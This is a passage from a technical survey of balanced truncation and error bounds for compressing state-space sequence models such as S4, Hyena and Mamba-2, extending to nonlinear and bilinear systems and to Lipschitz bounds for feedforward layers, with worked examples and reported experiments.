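The star and the bar denote complex conjugates, because the entries may be complex. Computers still round these numbers, and rounding matters most for states with long memories, whose denominators are close to zero. A strict certificate would have to include the rounding error.

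### Total energy and single tokens

Total energy is an awkward unit for text. Suppose that a text has $T$ tokens and that each token's vector has norm 1. The size of the whole input is then $\sqrt{T}$, and the theorem gives

$$\sqrt{\sum_k \|y_k - \hat{y}_k\|^2} \le 2(\sigma_{r+1} + \dots + \sigma_n)\sqrt{T}$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{T}$ shows that the root-mean-square error per token is at most twice the tail. But the whole error could fall on one token, so the theorem only limits the error at any single token to $2 \times \text{tail} \times \sqrt{T}$. With a tail of 0.01 and 10,000 tokens, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.02, but the bound allows an error of 2 at one token. That is twice the norm of any input vector, and a language model's answer can depend on one token.

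Young's convolution inequality gives a limit for each token that does not grow with the length of the text. Let $h_j$ be the full system's output $j$ steps after a single input of 1, and let $\hat{h}_j$ be the same for the reduced system. For one input and one output,

$$|y_k - \hat{y}_k| \le \max_i |u_i| \; \sum_{j \ge 0} |h_j - \hat{h}_j|$$

An input of $+1$s and $-1$s whose signs match those of the differences can bring the error arbitrarily close to this limit. The sum can be far smaller than the energy bound allows. For example, if we drop the only state of a one-state layer with $0 < a < 1$ and $\sigma = 0.01$, the sum is $0.01(1 + a)$, so the error at any token is less than 0.02, even after 10,000 tokens. Calculating the sum requires the reduced model, so we can calculate this bound only after choosing which states to keep.

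*Laughing Hyena Distillery* (Massaroli, Poli and colleagues, 2023) uses Young's inequality to justify fitting small linear systems directly to a layer's response $h$, without running any text through the network. If a fitted system's response is close to $h$, its outputs are close to the layer's outputs for every input of a given size.

### Layers that meet the conditions

State-space sequence models are an alternative to transformers for long inputs. They replace attention with recurrent layers that carry information forward in a state of fixed size. These layers update the state linearly and apply nonlinear functions only to their output, whereas a conventional recurrent network applies a nonlinear function to its state at every step.

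Ezoe and Sato (2024), in *Model Compression Method for S4 with Diagonal State Space Layers*, studied an early design of this kind. Each layer in their network contains 16 separate linear systems, which each turn one stream of numbers into another and have fixed coefficients once training ends. In one version of the layer, each decay rate is the negative of an exponential, so the system is always stable. In the other, training can produce either sign, and the formula doesn't rule out an unstable state. Ezoe and Sato truncate the continuous-time equations before converting the result into discrete time steps, so the bound they quote strictly applies to the continuous-time system.

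*Hankel Singular Value Regularization for Highly Compressible State Space Models* (Schwerdtner, Berman and Peherstorfer, 2025) builds stability into the step-by-step equations. It groups the states in pairs, and at each step a pair rotates by a learned angle and shrinks by a learned factor, which a tanh function keeps below 1. These layers satisfy the theorem's assumptions if the starting state is zero and the Gramians are exact.

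H3 and Hyena, two language-model designs that Massaroli and colleagues examine, contain long convolutions. Each output of a convolution is a weighted sum of past inputs, and the list of weights is called a filter. A filter of length $L$ is a linear system whose $L$ states store the last $L$ inputs. Each input stops affecting the system after $L$ steps, so the system is stable. The theorem therefore covers these convolutions too, even where the designers did not write them as state equations.

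### Do trained layers have small tails?

A layer can meet every condition and still have no useful small approximation, because its Hankel singular values may all be large. Ezoe and Sato found this in a four-layer network that classified film reviews as positive or negative. With 128 states in each linear system, the network classified 82.16% of the test reviews correctly. After balanced truncation, its accuracy was 50.13% with 64 states and 50.36% with 8, about the same as guessing.

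This result could be expected from the Hankel singular values. Very few of them were small, and every linear system with $r$ states has an error gain of at least $\sigma_{r+1}$, so no other linear system with 8 states would have come close to reproducing the layers either.

Ezoe and Sato then trained the truncated network further. With 8 states per system, it reached 84.12% accuracy, better than the original network. A network of the same size trained from the standard starting values reached only 80.71%. They note that the theory of balanced truncation doesn't predict this improvement. Since 8 states cannot reproduce the original layers, the retrained network must solve the task with different ones, so it isn't a simplified explanation of the original network, even though it classifies well.

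The tail of the Hankel singular values varies a great deal between designs. Massaroli and colleagues found that the values fall quickly for H3 filters and more slowly for Hyena filters. In both designs, the filters need many states at first and fewer as training proceeds.

Their main method fits a sum of decaying waves to each filter instead of truncating it. With 16 states per filter, a version of Hyena with 154 million parameters scored 43.1% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, compared with 43.2% for the original. With 8 states, it scored zero. The 16-state version's relative errors in the logits stayed below 1% up to the 99.99th percentile, and the largest were on logits close to zero.

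They also tried balanced truncation on H3, Hyena and the modified Hyena. In all three, the measured error sometimes rose as they kept more states, and at least one layer showed signs of numerical instability. The theoretical bound always falls as states are added, but the true error can rise while staying below the bound. Numerical instability would mean that the computed model was not the one in the theorem.

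### Training layers to be easy to truncate

Schwerdtner and colleagues make the tails small by adding the sum of all the layers' Hankel singular values to the training loss. Gradient training needs a penalty that changes smoothly with the weights. Individual singular values can have kinks where two cross, but Schwerdtner and colleagues prove that the sum is smooth. The paired states also reduce the number of operations needed to compute the Gramians from about $n^3$ to $n^2$.

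After training, they use balanced truncation to remove states and do not retrain. The table gives the networks' test accuracy after they remove an average of 80% of the states per layer.

| Task | States per layer before truncation | Ordinary training | Training with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale photographs, 10 classes | 384 | 21.1% | 81.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 128 | 11.1% | 98.9% |
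| Film reviews | 192 | 51.3% | 87.0% |
| Connected points, short sequences | 256 | 50.4% | 50.5% |
| Connected points, long sequences | 256 | 50.2% | 54.0% |

Guessing would score about 10% on the first two tasks and 50% on the rest. The penalty preserved nearly all the accuracy on photographs, digits and reviews. It helped little on the two tasks that ask whether a path connects two points in an image. On the shorter version of that task, it also barely changed the singular values, so the poor result is consistent with the theory.

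The method can choose a different number of states for each layer. One rule is to keep enough states to retain 99% of the sum of the layer's Hankel singular values. The discarded values then add up to at most 1% of that sum, so the layer's error gain is at most 2% of the sum. This is a worst-case bound on the layer's linear system, and it requires almost no computation beyond the truncation.

The penalty has to be applied during training. This approach can't make an existing network easier to truncate, because a change of coordinates doesn't alter the Hankel singular values. This seriously limits its use for interpretability, since researchers usually want to explain a network that someone else has already trained. But a developer who wanted certifiable layers could train for them from the start.

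Chahine and colleagues truncate during training. At intervals, they compute each layer's Hankel singular values, drop the states whose values together make up less than a set share of the total, and continue training. On photographs, they cut a network from 384 states per layer to an average of 93 and reached 85.7% accuracy, compared with 86.5% for the full network and 81.8% for one that started with about 93 states. On handwritten digits, a network cut from 256 states to 13 reached 95.9%, compared with 97.3% for the full network. On three other tasks, including film reviews, networks trained at the small size from the start did about as well as the truncated ones or slightly better.

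Dropping a state early is safe only if it would have stayed unimportant. Chahine and colleagues prove a limit on how far each Hankel singular value can move in one training step, but they concede that they cannot guarantee the ranking will hold, although it mostly did in their experiments. The error bound covers each truncation when it happens. Training then changes the weights, so the theorem does not limit the difference between the final small network and the large one that training without truncation would have produced.

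Chahine and colleagues also tested a penalty on the Hankel singular values. Their version made training about 17 times slower, and accuracy on handwritten digits never exceeded 95.9%. Schwerdtner and colleagues kept 98.9% accuracy on the same task with a different network, so the loss of accuracy may come from the set-up rather than the penalty.

### From one layer to the whole network

The four layers of Ezoe and Sato's network contain 64 linear systems in total, and the theorem gives a separate bound for each. The theorem does not cover the later steps in each layer, where each output goes through a smooth nonlinear function called GELU and a weighted sum mixes the 16 outputs. It also does not cover the normalisation steps or the connections that bypass the layer.

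In the first layer, the original and truncated networks receive the same input, so the theorem applies directly. GELU's slope never exceeds about 1.13, so it enlarges the error by at most about 13%. From the second layer on, the two networks receive different inputs, and the error has two sources. First, the truncated layer's output differs from what the original layer would produce from the same input, and the theorem bounds this difference. Second, the original layer's output changes when its input changes, and bounding this change requires knowing the gain of the layer and of every nonlinear step before it.

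Hyena has a further complication. The output of one of its blocks at step $t$ is

$$y_t = q_t\,(h * kv)_t$$

where the star denotes convolution and $q$, $k$ and $v$ are three sequences computed from the text. Truncating the filter $h$ causes a bounded error in the convolution, but the block then multiplies this error by $q_t$. The filter's bound therefore becomes a bound on the block only if we also know how large $q_t$ can be. In later blocks, truncation has already changed all three sequences.

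A bound on the whole network may still be possible, but it would have to use more than the Hankel singular values. The theorem guarantees a bound for each linear system separately. For the whole network, these studies report accuracy on test examples or scores on language tasks, which measure average performance.

### Why Mamba breaks the theorem

Mamba, a later state-space design for language, computes some of its coefficients from the input. In its successor, Mamba-2, each layer has several heads, and each head keeps a matrix of states $H_t$ that follows

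$$H_t = a_tH_{t-1} + x_tB_t^T, \qquad y_t = H_tC_t + D \odot x_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the head's input, and $\odot$ denotes entrywise multiplication. The vector $B_t$ determines where the head writes in its state, $C_t$ determines what it reads, and $a_t$, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much of the old state it keeps. Because all three depend on the text, the model can store some tokens and skip others, which a layer with fixed coefficients cannot do.

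Letting $B_t$ and $C_t$ depend on the input also makes the layer nonlinear. In a one-state version where both equal the input, doubling the input also doubles $B_t$, which sets how strongly the layer writes the input to its state, and $C_t$, which sets how strongly it reads the state. The output scales with the product of all three, so it becomes eight times as large, and no fixed ratio relates the size of the output to the size of the input.

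The ranking of states also depends on the input text. A direction in the state that is unused for one text may be essential for another, because $B_t$ and $C_t$ differ between the two. A worst-case bound has to cover both texts. Chahine and colleagues suggest averaging the coefficients over inputs and then reducing the resulting fixed system. The theorem would then apply to the averaged system rather than the one the network runs.

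Shang, Cao and Han (2026) apply the idea of balanced truncation to trained Mamba-2 models in *Balanced State Subspaces with Spectral Rank Allocation for Mamba-2 State Compression*. They state that no balanced-truncation guarantee holds when the coefficients depend on the input. Instead of the Gramians, they use averages of $B_tB_t^T$ and $C_tC_t^T$ over 4,096 tokens of sample text. From these averages they find the $r$ directions, out of 128, that the model both writes and reads most strongly. These directions form the columns of a matrix $Q$, and the compressed layer replaces $B_t$ and $C_t$ with $Q^TB_t$ and $Q^TC_t$.

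They call this transformation exact, which is true only of the change of coordinates. At each step, Mamba-2 multiplies all the states of a head by the same number $a_t$, so rotating the states before or after that step gives the same result. The compressed model therefore matches the original when it keeps all 128 directions, as their tests confirm, and only approximates it when it keeps fewer.

The same algebra gives a formula for the error. If a head receives the same input before and after compression, its compressed state is always exactly $H_tQ$, so its output is wrong by

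$$H_t(I - QQ^T)C_t$$

A certificate could start here, but it would need a limit, over all possible texts, on how much the model can write into the discarded directions and later read back. Averages over sample text do not give such a limit, and Shang and colleagues instead test the compressed models on text.

Shang and colleagues tested five models with 130 million to 2.7 billion parameters. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The original models had perplexities from 10.9 to 25.2. Halving the number of states raised perplexity by 0.3 on average, and keeping a quarter raised it by 1.3. These results used a second method, which gives more states to layers with larger tails. Shang and colleagues show that this allocation minimises the sum of the squared tail values for a given number of states. That sum is calculated from sample averages, so minimising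 it does not bound the output error.

Another test shows that an average such as perplexity can hide large differences in recall. The researchers planted a five-digit number in a text of 512 tokens and checked whether the model could repeat it. The smallest model originally succeeded 76% of the time, but it never succeeded with a quarter of the states divided equally among its layers. When the researchers moved states to the three most sensitive layers without changing the total, success rose to 52%. Two of the allocations they tried had perplexities that differed by only 2% but success rates of 8% and 52%.

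The directions that the method keeps also depend on the sample text. When Shang and colleagues repeated the calculation with different samples, the sets of 64 directions overlapped by 76% to 91%, where random sets would overlap by 50%. Some directions turned by up to 90 degrees. Perplexity changed much less, by at most 1.5% of the original model's value when they kept half of the states. Noticeably different sets of directions can therefore produce similar behaviour, and a researcher who interprets one direction might not find it again with another sample.

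## Can the bound be extended to nonlinear systems?

The ranking of the states can change with the input in any nonlinear system, as in Mamba-2, but control theorists have recovered the twice-the-tail bound for some nonlinear systems. Their main results require that the effect of the starting state fades over time and that flipping the sign of the input flips the sign of the output. Networks that store information indefinitely fail the first condition, and recurrent networks with biases or relu units generally fail the second.

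### Energy functions for a single trajectory

Jacquelien Scherpen extended balancing to nonlinear systems in 1993. The method uses the same two energies as the linear one: the least input energy needed to reach a state, and the output energy released from it. In a nonlinear system, these energies are general functions of the state that two matrices can no longer describe, and the Hankel singular values also vary with the state.

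Take the one-state system

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x - x^3 + u, \qquad y = x$$

Reaching $x_0$ takes an input energy of at least $2x_0^2 + x_0^4$, and the output energy released from there is $\tfrac12\ln(1 + x_0^2)$. The square root of the ratio of output energy to minimum input energy is 0.5 near zero, as in the linear system without the cubic term. At $x_0 = 2$ it is only 0.18, because the cubic term increases the energy needed to reach large states and makes them decay faster.

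Besselink, van de Wouw and Nijmeijer note in *Model reduction of nonlinear systems with bounded incremental L2 gain* that the method has no error bound, is hard to compute, and guarantees only that the reduced model is stable near its resting state.

Each energy function involves one trajectory, but an error bound has to compare two. This doesn't matter in a linear system, because if two copies receive the same input, the input cancels when we subtract them. The difference then behaves like a single trajectory with no input, which the observability Gramian already covers. In a nonlinear system, the difference between two trajectories is usually not a trajectory of the system. Suppose the output is the product $x_1x_2$ and separate inputs drive the two states. Starting from $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$ with no input, the output stays at zero, so $x_2$ seems harmless to drop. But if an input holds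 $x_1$ at 10, dropping $x_2$ changes the output by 10.

### Two trajectories with the same input

A system is incrementally stable if two copies that start in different states and receive the same input stay close. If they also converge, the system is contracting. Kawano (2021), in *Controller Reduction for Nonlinear Systems by Generalized Differential Balancing*, uses an exponential version of contraction, in which

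$$|x(t) - x'(t)| \le k\,e^{-\lambda t}\,|x(0) - x'(0)|$$

for some positive constants $k$ and $\lambda$. The cubic system above satisfies this with $k = \lambda = 1$, since the slope of $-x - x^3$ is never greater than $-1$. With $+x^3$ instead, as in the earlier counterexample, copies that start at 0.9 and 1.1 move ever farther apart, so the system isn't contracting.

Truncation disturbs the system at every moment, so an error bound needs a property like contraction, which makes the effects of old disturbances fade. Without it, those effects can accumulate or push the system into behaviour that the reduced model does not share.

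Incremental balanced truncation, which Bart Besselink, Scherpen and two others published in full in 2014, defines its energy functions by comparing two copies of the system. For observability, the copies start in different states and receive the same input, and the function is the largest energy, over all inputs, of the difference between their outputs. For controllability, the copies start at rest and must reach two given states, and the function is the least possible energy of the sum of their inputs. According to the abstract of an earlier conference paper, *Generalized incremental balanced truncation for nonlinear systems* (2013), the method gives a computable error bound and guarantees stability for both zero and nonzero inputs. However, it applies only when the part of the dynamics that does not involve the input is odd, meaning $f(-x) = -f(x)$.

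### Why the dynamics have to be odd

The sum of the inputs and the oddness condition belong to the same argument. Consider a system

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(x) + Bu, \qquad y = Cx$$

in balanced coordinates, and drop only the last state. Let $\hat{x}$ be the state of the reduced model, with a zero in place of the dropped entry. The difference $x - \hat{x}$ determines the output error. Both models receive the same $u$, so the input cancels.

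We also need to relate the error to the size of the input, and the proof uses the sum $x + \hat{x}$ to do this. If $f$ is odd, $-\hat{x}$ is the reduced model's trajectory under input $-u$. The sum is therefore the difference between the full model's trajectory under $u$ and the reduced model's trajectory under $-u$. These inputs differ by $2u$, which gives the factor of 2 in the bound.

Let $D$ be the squared size of $x - \hat{x}$, with each entry weighted by its Hankel singular value, and let $S$ be the squared size of $x + \hat{x}$, weighted by the reciprocals. The Gramian conditions imply

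$$\frac{dD}{dt} \le -|y - \hat{y}|^2 + 2\sigma_n x_n e, \qquad \frac{dS}{dt} \le 4|u|^2 - \frac{2}{\sigma_n}x_n e$$

where $e$ is the rate at which the dropped state would start to move if the reduced model still had it. Multiplying the second inequality by $\sigma_n^2$ and adding it to the first cancels the terms with $e$. Since $D$ and $S$ start at zero and cannot be negative, integrating over time gives

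$$\|y - \hat{y}\| \le 2\sigma_n\|u\|$$

The reduced model is also balanced and odd, so an engineer can remove more states the same way and add up the errors, as in the linear proof.

Prajna and Sandberg had already used sums and differences in this way for systems with polynomial equations, in *On Model Reduction of Polynomial Dynamical Systems* (2005). Their bound has the same factor $2\sigma$, but it holds only near the resting state and for inputs below a certain size. They do not list oddness as an assumption, but their inequality for the sum requires it. The inequality has to hold for every pair of states in the region, and it fails when one state is almost the exact negative of the other unless $f(-x) = -f(x)$.

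### What the incremental functions cost to compute

Each incremental energy function depends on a pair of states, so for a system with $n$ state variables it has $2n$ variables. Tabulating such a function for just five state variables, with ten values per variable, would take $10^{10}$ entries. The observability function also requires a search over all inputs at every entry.

Engineers reduce the computation by restricting the functions to quadratic forms, each described by a single matrix. Prajna and Sandberg look for these matrices with sum-of-squares programming, which proves that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares, as in $x^2 - 2x + 2 = (x-1)^2 + 1$. Standard optimisation software can search for such a decomposition. Some polynomials that are never negative have no such decomposition, so the search can fail even when suitable matrices exist. Prajna and Sandberg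 also acknowledge that incremental Gramians are harder to compute in practice than ordinary ones.

The restriction to quadratic forms usually makes the bound larger too. A quadratic form has the same proportions at every distance from the origin, so it has to be large enough for the worst state.

### One matrix for every state

Kawano's method, generalized differential balancing, compares trajectories that are infinitely close together. A tiny difference $\delta x$ between two trajectories with the same input follows the linear equation

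$$\frac{d\,\delta x}{dt} = J(x)\,\delta x$$

where $J(x)$ is the Jacobian of $f$, the matrix of its slopes at the current state. The generalized Gramians are constant positive definite matrices $X$ and $Y$ that satisfy

$$J(x)X + XJ(x)^T + BB^T \preceq 0, \qquad YJ(x) + J(x)^TY + C^TC \preceq 0$$

for every state $x$. The symbol $\preceq 0$ means that the matrix on the left has no positive eigenvalues. In a linear system $J(x)$ is always $A$, and these are the relaxed Lyapunov inequalities of the linear theory. With a small extra term $\varepsilon X$ or $\varepsilon Y$, with $\varepsilon > 0$, the inequalities also prove stability. The first then guarantees contraction for a broad class of inputs, while the second guarantees it only for constant ones.

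Kawano extends the argument from tiny differences to large ones by averaging the Jacobian along the straight line between two states, $x$ and $x'$. Multiplying this average by $x - x'$ gives exactly $f(x) - f(x')$. A constant $X$ that works at every point on the line also works for the average. This step would fail if $X$ varied from point to point, so the method requires one matrix for all states.

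Balancing and truncation then work as before, with $X$ and $Y$ in place of $P$ and $Q$. Kawano proves that for an odd $f$, a system that starts at rest, and any input of finite energy,

$$\|y - y_r\| \le 2(\sigma_{r+1} + \dots + \sigma_n)\|u\|$$

So the linear bound still holds unchanged if the matrices exist, though Kawano notes that it isn't clear when they do. When they exist there are often many, and an engineer can look for a pair with a convenient form. For instance, block-diagonal matrices let the engineer reduce each part of a larger system separately.

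The inequalities must hold at infinitely many states, but a finite test is often enough. If every Jacobian is a weighted average of matrices from a finite, fixed set, we only need to check the matrices in that set. In a recurrent network with tanh units, each slope lies between 0 and 1, so we get the fixed matrices by setting each slope to 0 or 1. With $n$ units there can be $2^n$ combinations, so this test is practical only for networks that are small or have a helpful structure.

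### A network with two neurons

Consider a recurrent network with two neurons:

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = -x_1 + 0.1\tanh(x_2) + u, \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = -x_2 + 0.1\tanh(x_1), \qquad y = x_1$$

The input reaches only the first neuron, and the output comes only from that neuron. We want to drop the second neuron and keep the circuit $dx_1/dt = -x_1 + u$.

Let us try a diagonal matrix with entries $p$ and $q$ for both $X$ and $Y$. The hardest case for both inequalities is when both tanh slopes equal 1, and there they reduce to

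$$2q(2p - 1) \ge 0.01(p + q)^2$$

With $p = 1$ and $q = 0.0051$, the left side is 0.0102 and the right side is 0.0101, so the matrix $\mathrm{diag}(1, 0.0051)$ satisfies the condition. Because tanh is odd, Kawano's theorem applies, and dropping the second neuron causes an error gain of at most $2 \times 0.0051 = 0.0102$.

This bound is almost exact. For small signals $\tanh(x) \approx x$, so under a small constant input the full network settles at $1/(1 - 0.01) = 1.0101$ times the input, while the circuit settles at the input itself. The error gain is therefore at least 0.0101. Stronger inputs produce relatively smaller errors because tanh flattens out. With a constant input of 10, the final error is about 0.1% of the input.

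Because the matrix is diagonal, balancing does not mix the neurons, and the certificate covers a circuit in the network's own components.

If we raise the coupling from 0.1 to $k$, the smallest bound that a diagonal matrix can give is $k^2/(1 - k^2)$. This is 0.33 for a coupling of 0.5 and 4.3 for 0.9. With a coupling of 1, the condition becomes $-2q \ge (p - q)^2$, which no positive $q$ can satisfy. Non-diagonal matrices don't help either.

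The method fails at $k = 1$ because no finite error gain exists there. The two neurons reinforce each other so strongly that a tiny input has a large effect. With a constant input of 0.001, the full network settles at about 0.115 and the circuit at 0.001, so the error is more than a hundred times the input. The ratio of error to input grows without limit as the input shrinks.

### A hundred states cut to five

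Kawano's example of model reduction is a chain of 100 states. Each decays at rate 3, and neighbouring states pull on each other with a force equal to the sine of their difference. The input acts on the first state, which is also the output. Kawano computed a Gramian and found that the error bound becomes very large for reduced models with fewer than five states. In simulations with the inputs $\sin t + \sin 3t$ and a constant 1, a model with five states closely followed the original, while a model with two states behaved differently.

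However, the bound does not hold over all states of this chain, because no constant matrix satisfies the inequalities everywhere. When the states alternate between 0 and $\pi$, the cosine of every difference is $-1$, so the links push small deviations apart and the Jacobian has an eigenvalue close to $+1$. Nearby trajectories separate there, whatever matrix we use to measure distance. Kawano checked the inequalities on 199 fixed matrices, each changing at most one of the chain's 99 links. In the real system all the links change at once, so its Jacobians are not averages of those 199 matrices.

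The two simulations are therefore the only evidence that the five-state model matches the original. A restricted bound may still be possible. Neither simulated input pushes neighbouring states more than about 1.5 apart, and within that distance every link is stabilising. Kawano's theory also allows the inequalities to be limited to a convex region that the system never leaves. But the bound would need a matrix that satisfies the inequalities throughout that region, and it would cover only inputs too weak to drive the system out.

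### Biases and ReLU

A bias usually destroys the symmetry. Suppose the second neuron in the small network receives $0.1\tanh(x_1 + 1)$. This function is symmetric about $x_1 = -1$, but the network now rests at a value of $x_1$ close to zero. Kawano's theorem allows any centre of symmetry, as long as the whole system is symmetric about the same point and starts there. Nothing in ordinary training makes the biases meet this condition.

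The function $\mathrm{relu}(s)$ isn't odd about any point. An odd function has equal slopes at equal distances on either side of its centre, whereas relu has slope 0 for all negative inputs and slope 1 for all positive ones. Its corner at zero also violates Kawano's assumption of smooth slopes.

If a system is not odd, we lose the error bound but keep the rest of the theory. For example, Kawano shows that the system $dx/dt = -x - x^2 - x^3 + u$ is not odd but still has a controllability Gramian and is contracting. The matrices for the two-neuron network also remain valid after we add a bias, because the slopes of tanh still lie between 0 and 1. Only the step that uses the mirror image fails, so we need another way to bound the error.

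### Following the error around a loop

Besselink and colleagues avoid the symmetry requirement by reducing only part of the system. They consider a large linear system in a loop with a small nonlinear one, a common arrangement in machines, where friction, for instance, may act at one joint. The linear part receives the external input and a signal from the nonlinear part. It produces the output and returns a signal to the nonlinear part. Balanced truncation shrinks the linear part and leaves the nonlinear part unchanged.

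The nonlinear part needs a finite incremental gain $\mu$, the largest factor by which it can enlarge the difference between two signals. Suppose that no gain of the linear part exceeds $\gamma$ and that the linear theorem bounds the truncation error by $\epsilon$. If $(\gamma + \epsilon)\mu < 1$, their bound on the error gain of the whole system simplifies to

$$\frac{\epsilon}{(1 - \gamma\mu)\,\bigl(1 - (\gamma + \epsilon)\mu\bigr)}$$

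The condition means that a difference shrinks each time it goes around the loop. The denominators account for the repeated trips. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the bound is 0.04 when $\mu = 0.5$ but 1.1 when $\mu = 0.9$. An engineer can calculate the bound before building the reduced model, then tighten it using that model's actual gains.

This reasoning works for relu, whose incremental gain is 1, and for units with biases, if we measure signals from the resting state. In the two-neuron network, a change in $x_1$ is at most a tenth as large when it reaches $x_2$ and at most a hundredth as large when it returns to $x_1$. Even with biases or relu units, the error gain from freezing $x_2$ at its resting value is therefore at most $0.01/0.99 = 0.0101$, which is slightly better than the first bound.

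Why use balancing at all, then? Loop gains ignore signs. Suppose that the coupling strength is 1 and the second neuron inhibits the first, so that

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = -x_1 - \tanh(x_2) + u, \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = -x_2 + \tanh(x_1)$$

The loop gain is 1, so the argument from loop gains gives no bound. Kawano's inequalities take the minus sign into account, and $\mathrm{diag}(1, 0.5)$ satisfies both. The resulting bound is 1, twice the error for small constant inputs. A bound that allows an error as large as the input is hardly useful, but it would be smaller with weaker inhibition.

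The method of Besselink and colleagues reduces a system most when its linear part is large, which is not the case in a recurrent network where every unit is nonlinear. A network with finite depth and no recurrence has no loop, so an error passes through each layer only once.

### Systems with several resting states

With a coupling of 2, the original two-neuron network can store one bit because it has two stable resting states, one with both neurons near 1.9 and one with both near $-1.9$. A brief input can move it from one state to the other. The output then stays near its new value after the input ends, while the one-neuron circuit returns to zero. The error therefore has infinite energy, so no bound proportional to the input can hold.

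*Model reduction by balanced truncation of dominant Lure systems* (Padoan, Forni and Sepulchre, 2020) gives a weaker guarantee for systems that switch or oscillate. A Lur'e system is a linear system whose output feeds back into it through one fixed nonlinear function. The method splits the linear part into $p$ dominant modes, which decay slowly or grow, and a remainder that decays faster than a chosen rate. It leaves the dominant modes unchanged, much as engineers do with the unstable part of a system, and applies balanced truncation to the rest.

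If the truncation error is small enough compared with the slope of the nonlinear function, the full and reduced systems have the same number of dominant modes. That number limits their long-run behavior. With no dominant modes, every bounded trajectory approaches the same resting state. With one, each bounded trajectory approaches one of possibly several resting states. With two, it may also settle into a repeating cycle.

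Padoan and colleagues tested the method on a model of heat flowing along a rod, with 29 temperatures and a controller that makes them oscillate. They reduced this model to three, four and five states. The error in the linear part was at most 0.0033 with three states and 0.000023 with five, and the conditions of their theorem held for all three reduced models.

The error bound covers only the linear part. Even when the linear error is small, two oscillating models can have slightly different periods, so their outputs can drift apart. If the periods differ by 1%, the models are half a cycle apart after about 50 cycles, and one peaks while the other is at its lowest. Similarly, an input close to a switching threshold may switch the full system but not the reduced one. For a network that makes decisions and remembers them, knowing that both models have the same kind of long-run behaviour is therefore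 a much weaker guarantee than knowing that their outputs agree.

### Products of inputs and states

Another line of research allows inputs and states to multiply one another. In a bilinear system, some terms are products of an input and a state. A quadratic-bilinear system also has products of two states:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = Ax + Bu + N(u \otimes x) + H(x \otimes x), \qquad y = Cx$$

Here $u \otimes x$ is the list of all products of an input and a state, and $x \otimes x$ is the list of all products of two states. The matrices $N$ and $H$ give their weights.

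This class is larger than it looks, because many other systems fit the form after we add states. In the cubic system from the start of this section, let $w = x^2$. Then

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x - xw + u, \qquad \frac{dw}{dt} = -2w - 2w^2 + 2xu$$

and no term multiplies more than two quantities.

In *Tree-based solution representations for quadratic bilinear systems and their consequences* (July 2026), Redmann proved an error bound for balanced truncation of these systems. Redmann notes that earlier bounds for nonlinear systems assume a global limit on how fast two trajectories can separate, which quadratic terms violate. The proof uses an infinite series for the solution. The first term ignores products of states, and each later term combines earlier ones in pairs, so binary trees can index all the combinations.

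The controllability Gramian adds up the contributions of the whole series and satisfies

$$AP + PA^T + BB^T + N(I \otimes P)N^T + H(P \otimes P)H^T = 0$$

The equation for $P$ has a real solution only if the quadratic terms are weak enough. For the one-state system $dx/dt = -x + hx^2 + u$, the equation is $h^2P^2 - 2P + 1 = 0$, which has a real solution only when $|h| \le 1$.

Redmann's bound has the form

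$$\max_{0 \le t \le T}|y(t) - \hat{y}(t)| \le \sqrt{E}\,\sqrt{F(u)}$$

The number $E$ depends on the full and reduced models, and $F(u)$ depends on the input. The left side is the largest error at any moment, which is more useful than total energy for applications such as text. Also, $f$ doesn't have to be odd.

The price is a limit on the input. $F(u)$ is an infinite series, and it may not converge. If the input never exceeds $c$ in size and has total energy $\|u\|^2$ up to time $T$, Redmann shows that the series converges when

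$$\tfrac12\,(cT)^2\,e^{2\|u\|^2} < 1$$

For a constant input of 1, this condition guarantees a finite bound only up to about $T = 0.7$. In a system without products of inputs and states, the exponential factor disappears and the limit rises to 1.4. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the bound may stay finite for longer. Still, many systems would barely have begun to respond by these times.

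The results are much better in the bilinear case, where $H = 0$. The series has only one term, so $F(u) = \|u\|^2e^{\|u\|^2}$, which is finite for any input of finite energy. For an input with energy 10, this makes the bound about 150 times as large as a simple proportional one. The number $E$ is a weighted sum of the discarded Hankel singular values, so we can still use these values to tell which states are safe to drop. Bilinear systems are also the closest class in this section to Mamba, where the input also multiplies the state. But Mamba's reading vector $C_t$ changes with the text, unlike Redmann's fixed matrix $C$.

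When the system has quadratic terms, $E$ also contains terms that do not explicitly include the discarded values. Redmann does not settle whether small discarded values make the bound small, and suggests that products such as $\sigma_1\sigma_{r+1}$ may have to be small too. An engineer can evaluate $E$ for a particular reduced model, but cannot yet rely on the discarded values alone to choose how many states to keep.

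## How much can an error inside a feedforward network or transformer grow before the output?

An error passes through a feedforward network once, and each layer can multiply it by at most that layer's gain. Mathematicians and most neural network researchers call the gain a Lipschitz constant. If we know the layers' gains and the error that each simplified layer introduces, we can bound the error at the output. Unlike nonlinear balancing, this doesn't require odd symmetry.

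### Replacing one layer at a time

Suppose the original network applies layers $f_1, \dots, f_n$ in order and the simplified network applies $g_1, \dots, g_n$. We can turn the original into the simplified network by replacing $f_1$ with $g_1$, then $f_2$ with $g_2$, and so on.

The $k$-th replacement changes only layer $k$. Before and after it, that layer receives the same activation $\hat{h}_{k-1}$, which comes from the $k-1$ layers that we have already simplified. Its output therefore changes by at most the local error

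$$\epsilon_k = \max_{z \in Z} \| g_k(\hat{h}_{k-1}(z)) - f_k(\hat{h}_{k-1}(z)) \|$$

The later layers are still the original ones. If their gains are $K_{k+1}, \dots, K_n$, they enlarge this change by at most the product of those gains. Adding up the $n$ changes gives

$$\| f_C(z) - f(z) \| \le \sum_{k=1}^{n} \epsilon_k \, K_{k+1} K_{k+2} \cdots K_n$$

The table shows the bound for 12 layers, each with a local error of 0.01.

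| Gain of each layer | Bound on the output error |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.12 |
| 1.5 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 41 |

With a gain of 1.5, the first layer's error alone contributes a third of the total, because it passes through 11 more layers.

*Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2018) uses this argument to decide how far each weight matrix can be simplified by dropping its smallest singular values. The rule drops singular values below a cutoff, set as a fraction of the largest one, and that fraction is inversely proportional to the product of all the gains. For 12 layers with gain 1.5, an input of size 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, the cutoff is only about 0.002% of the largest singular value.

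### Where to measure the local error

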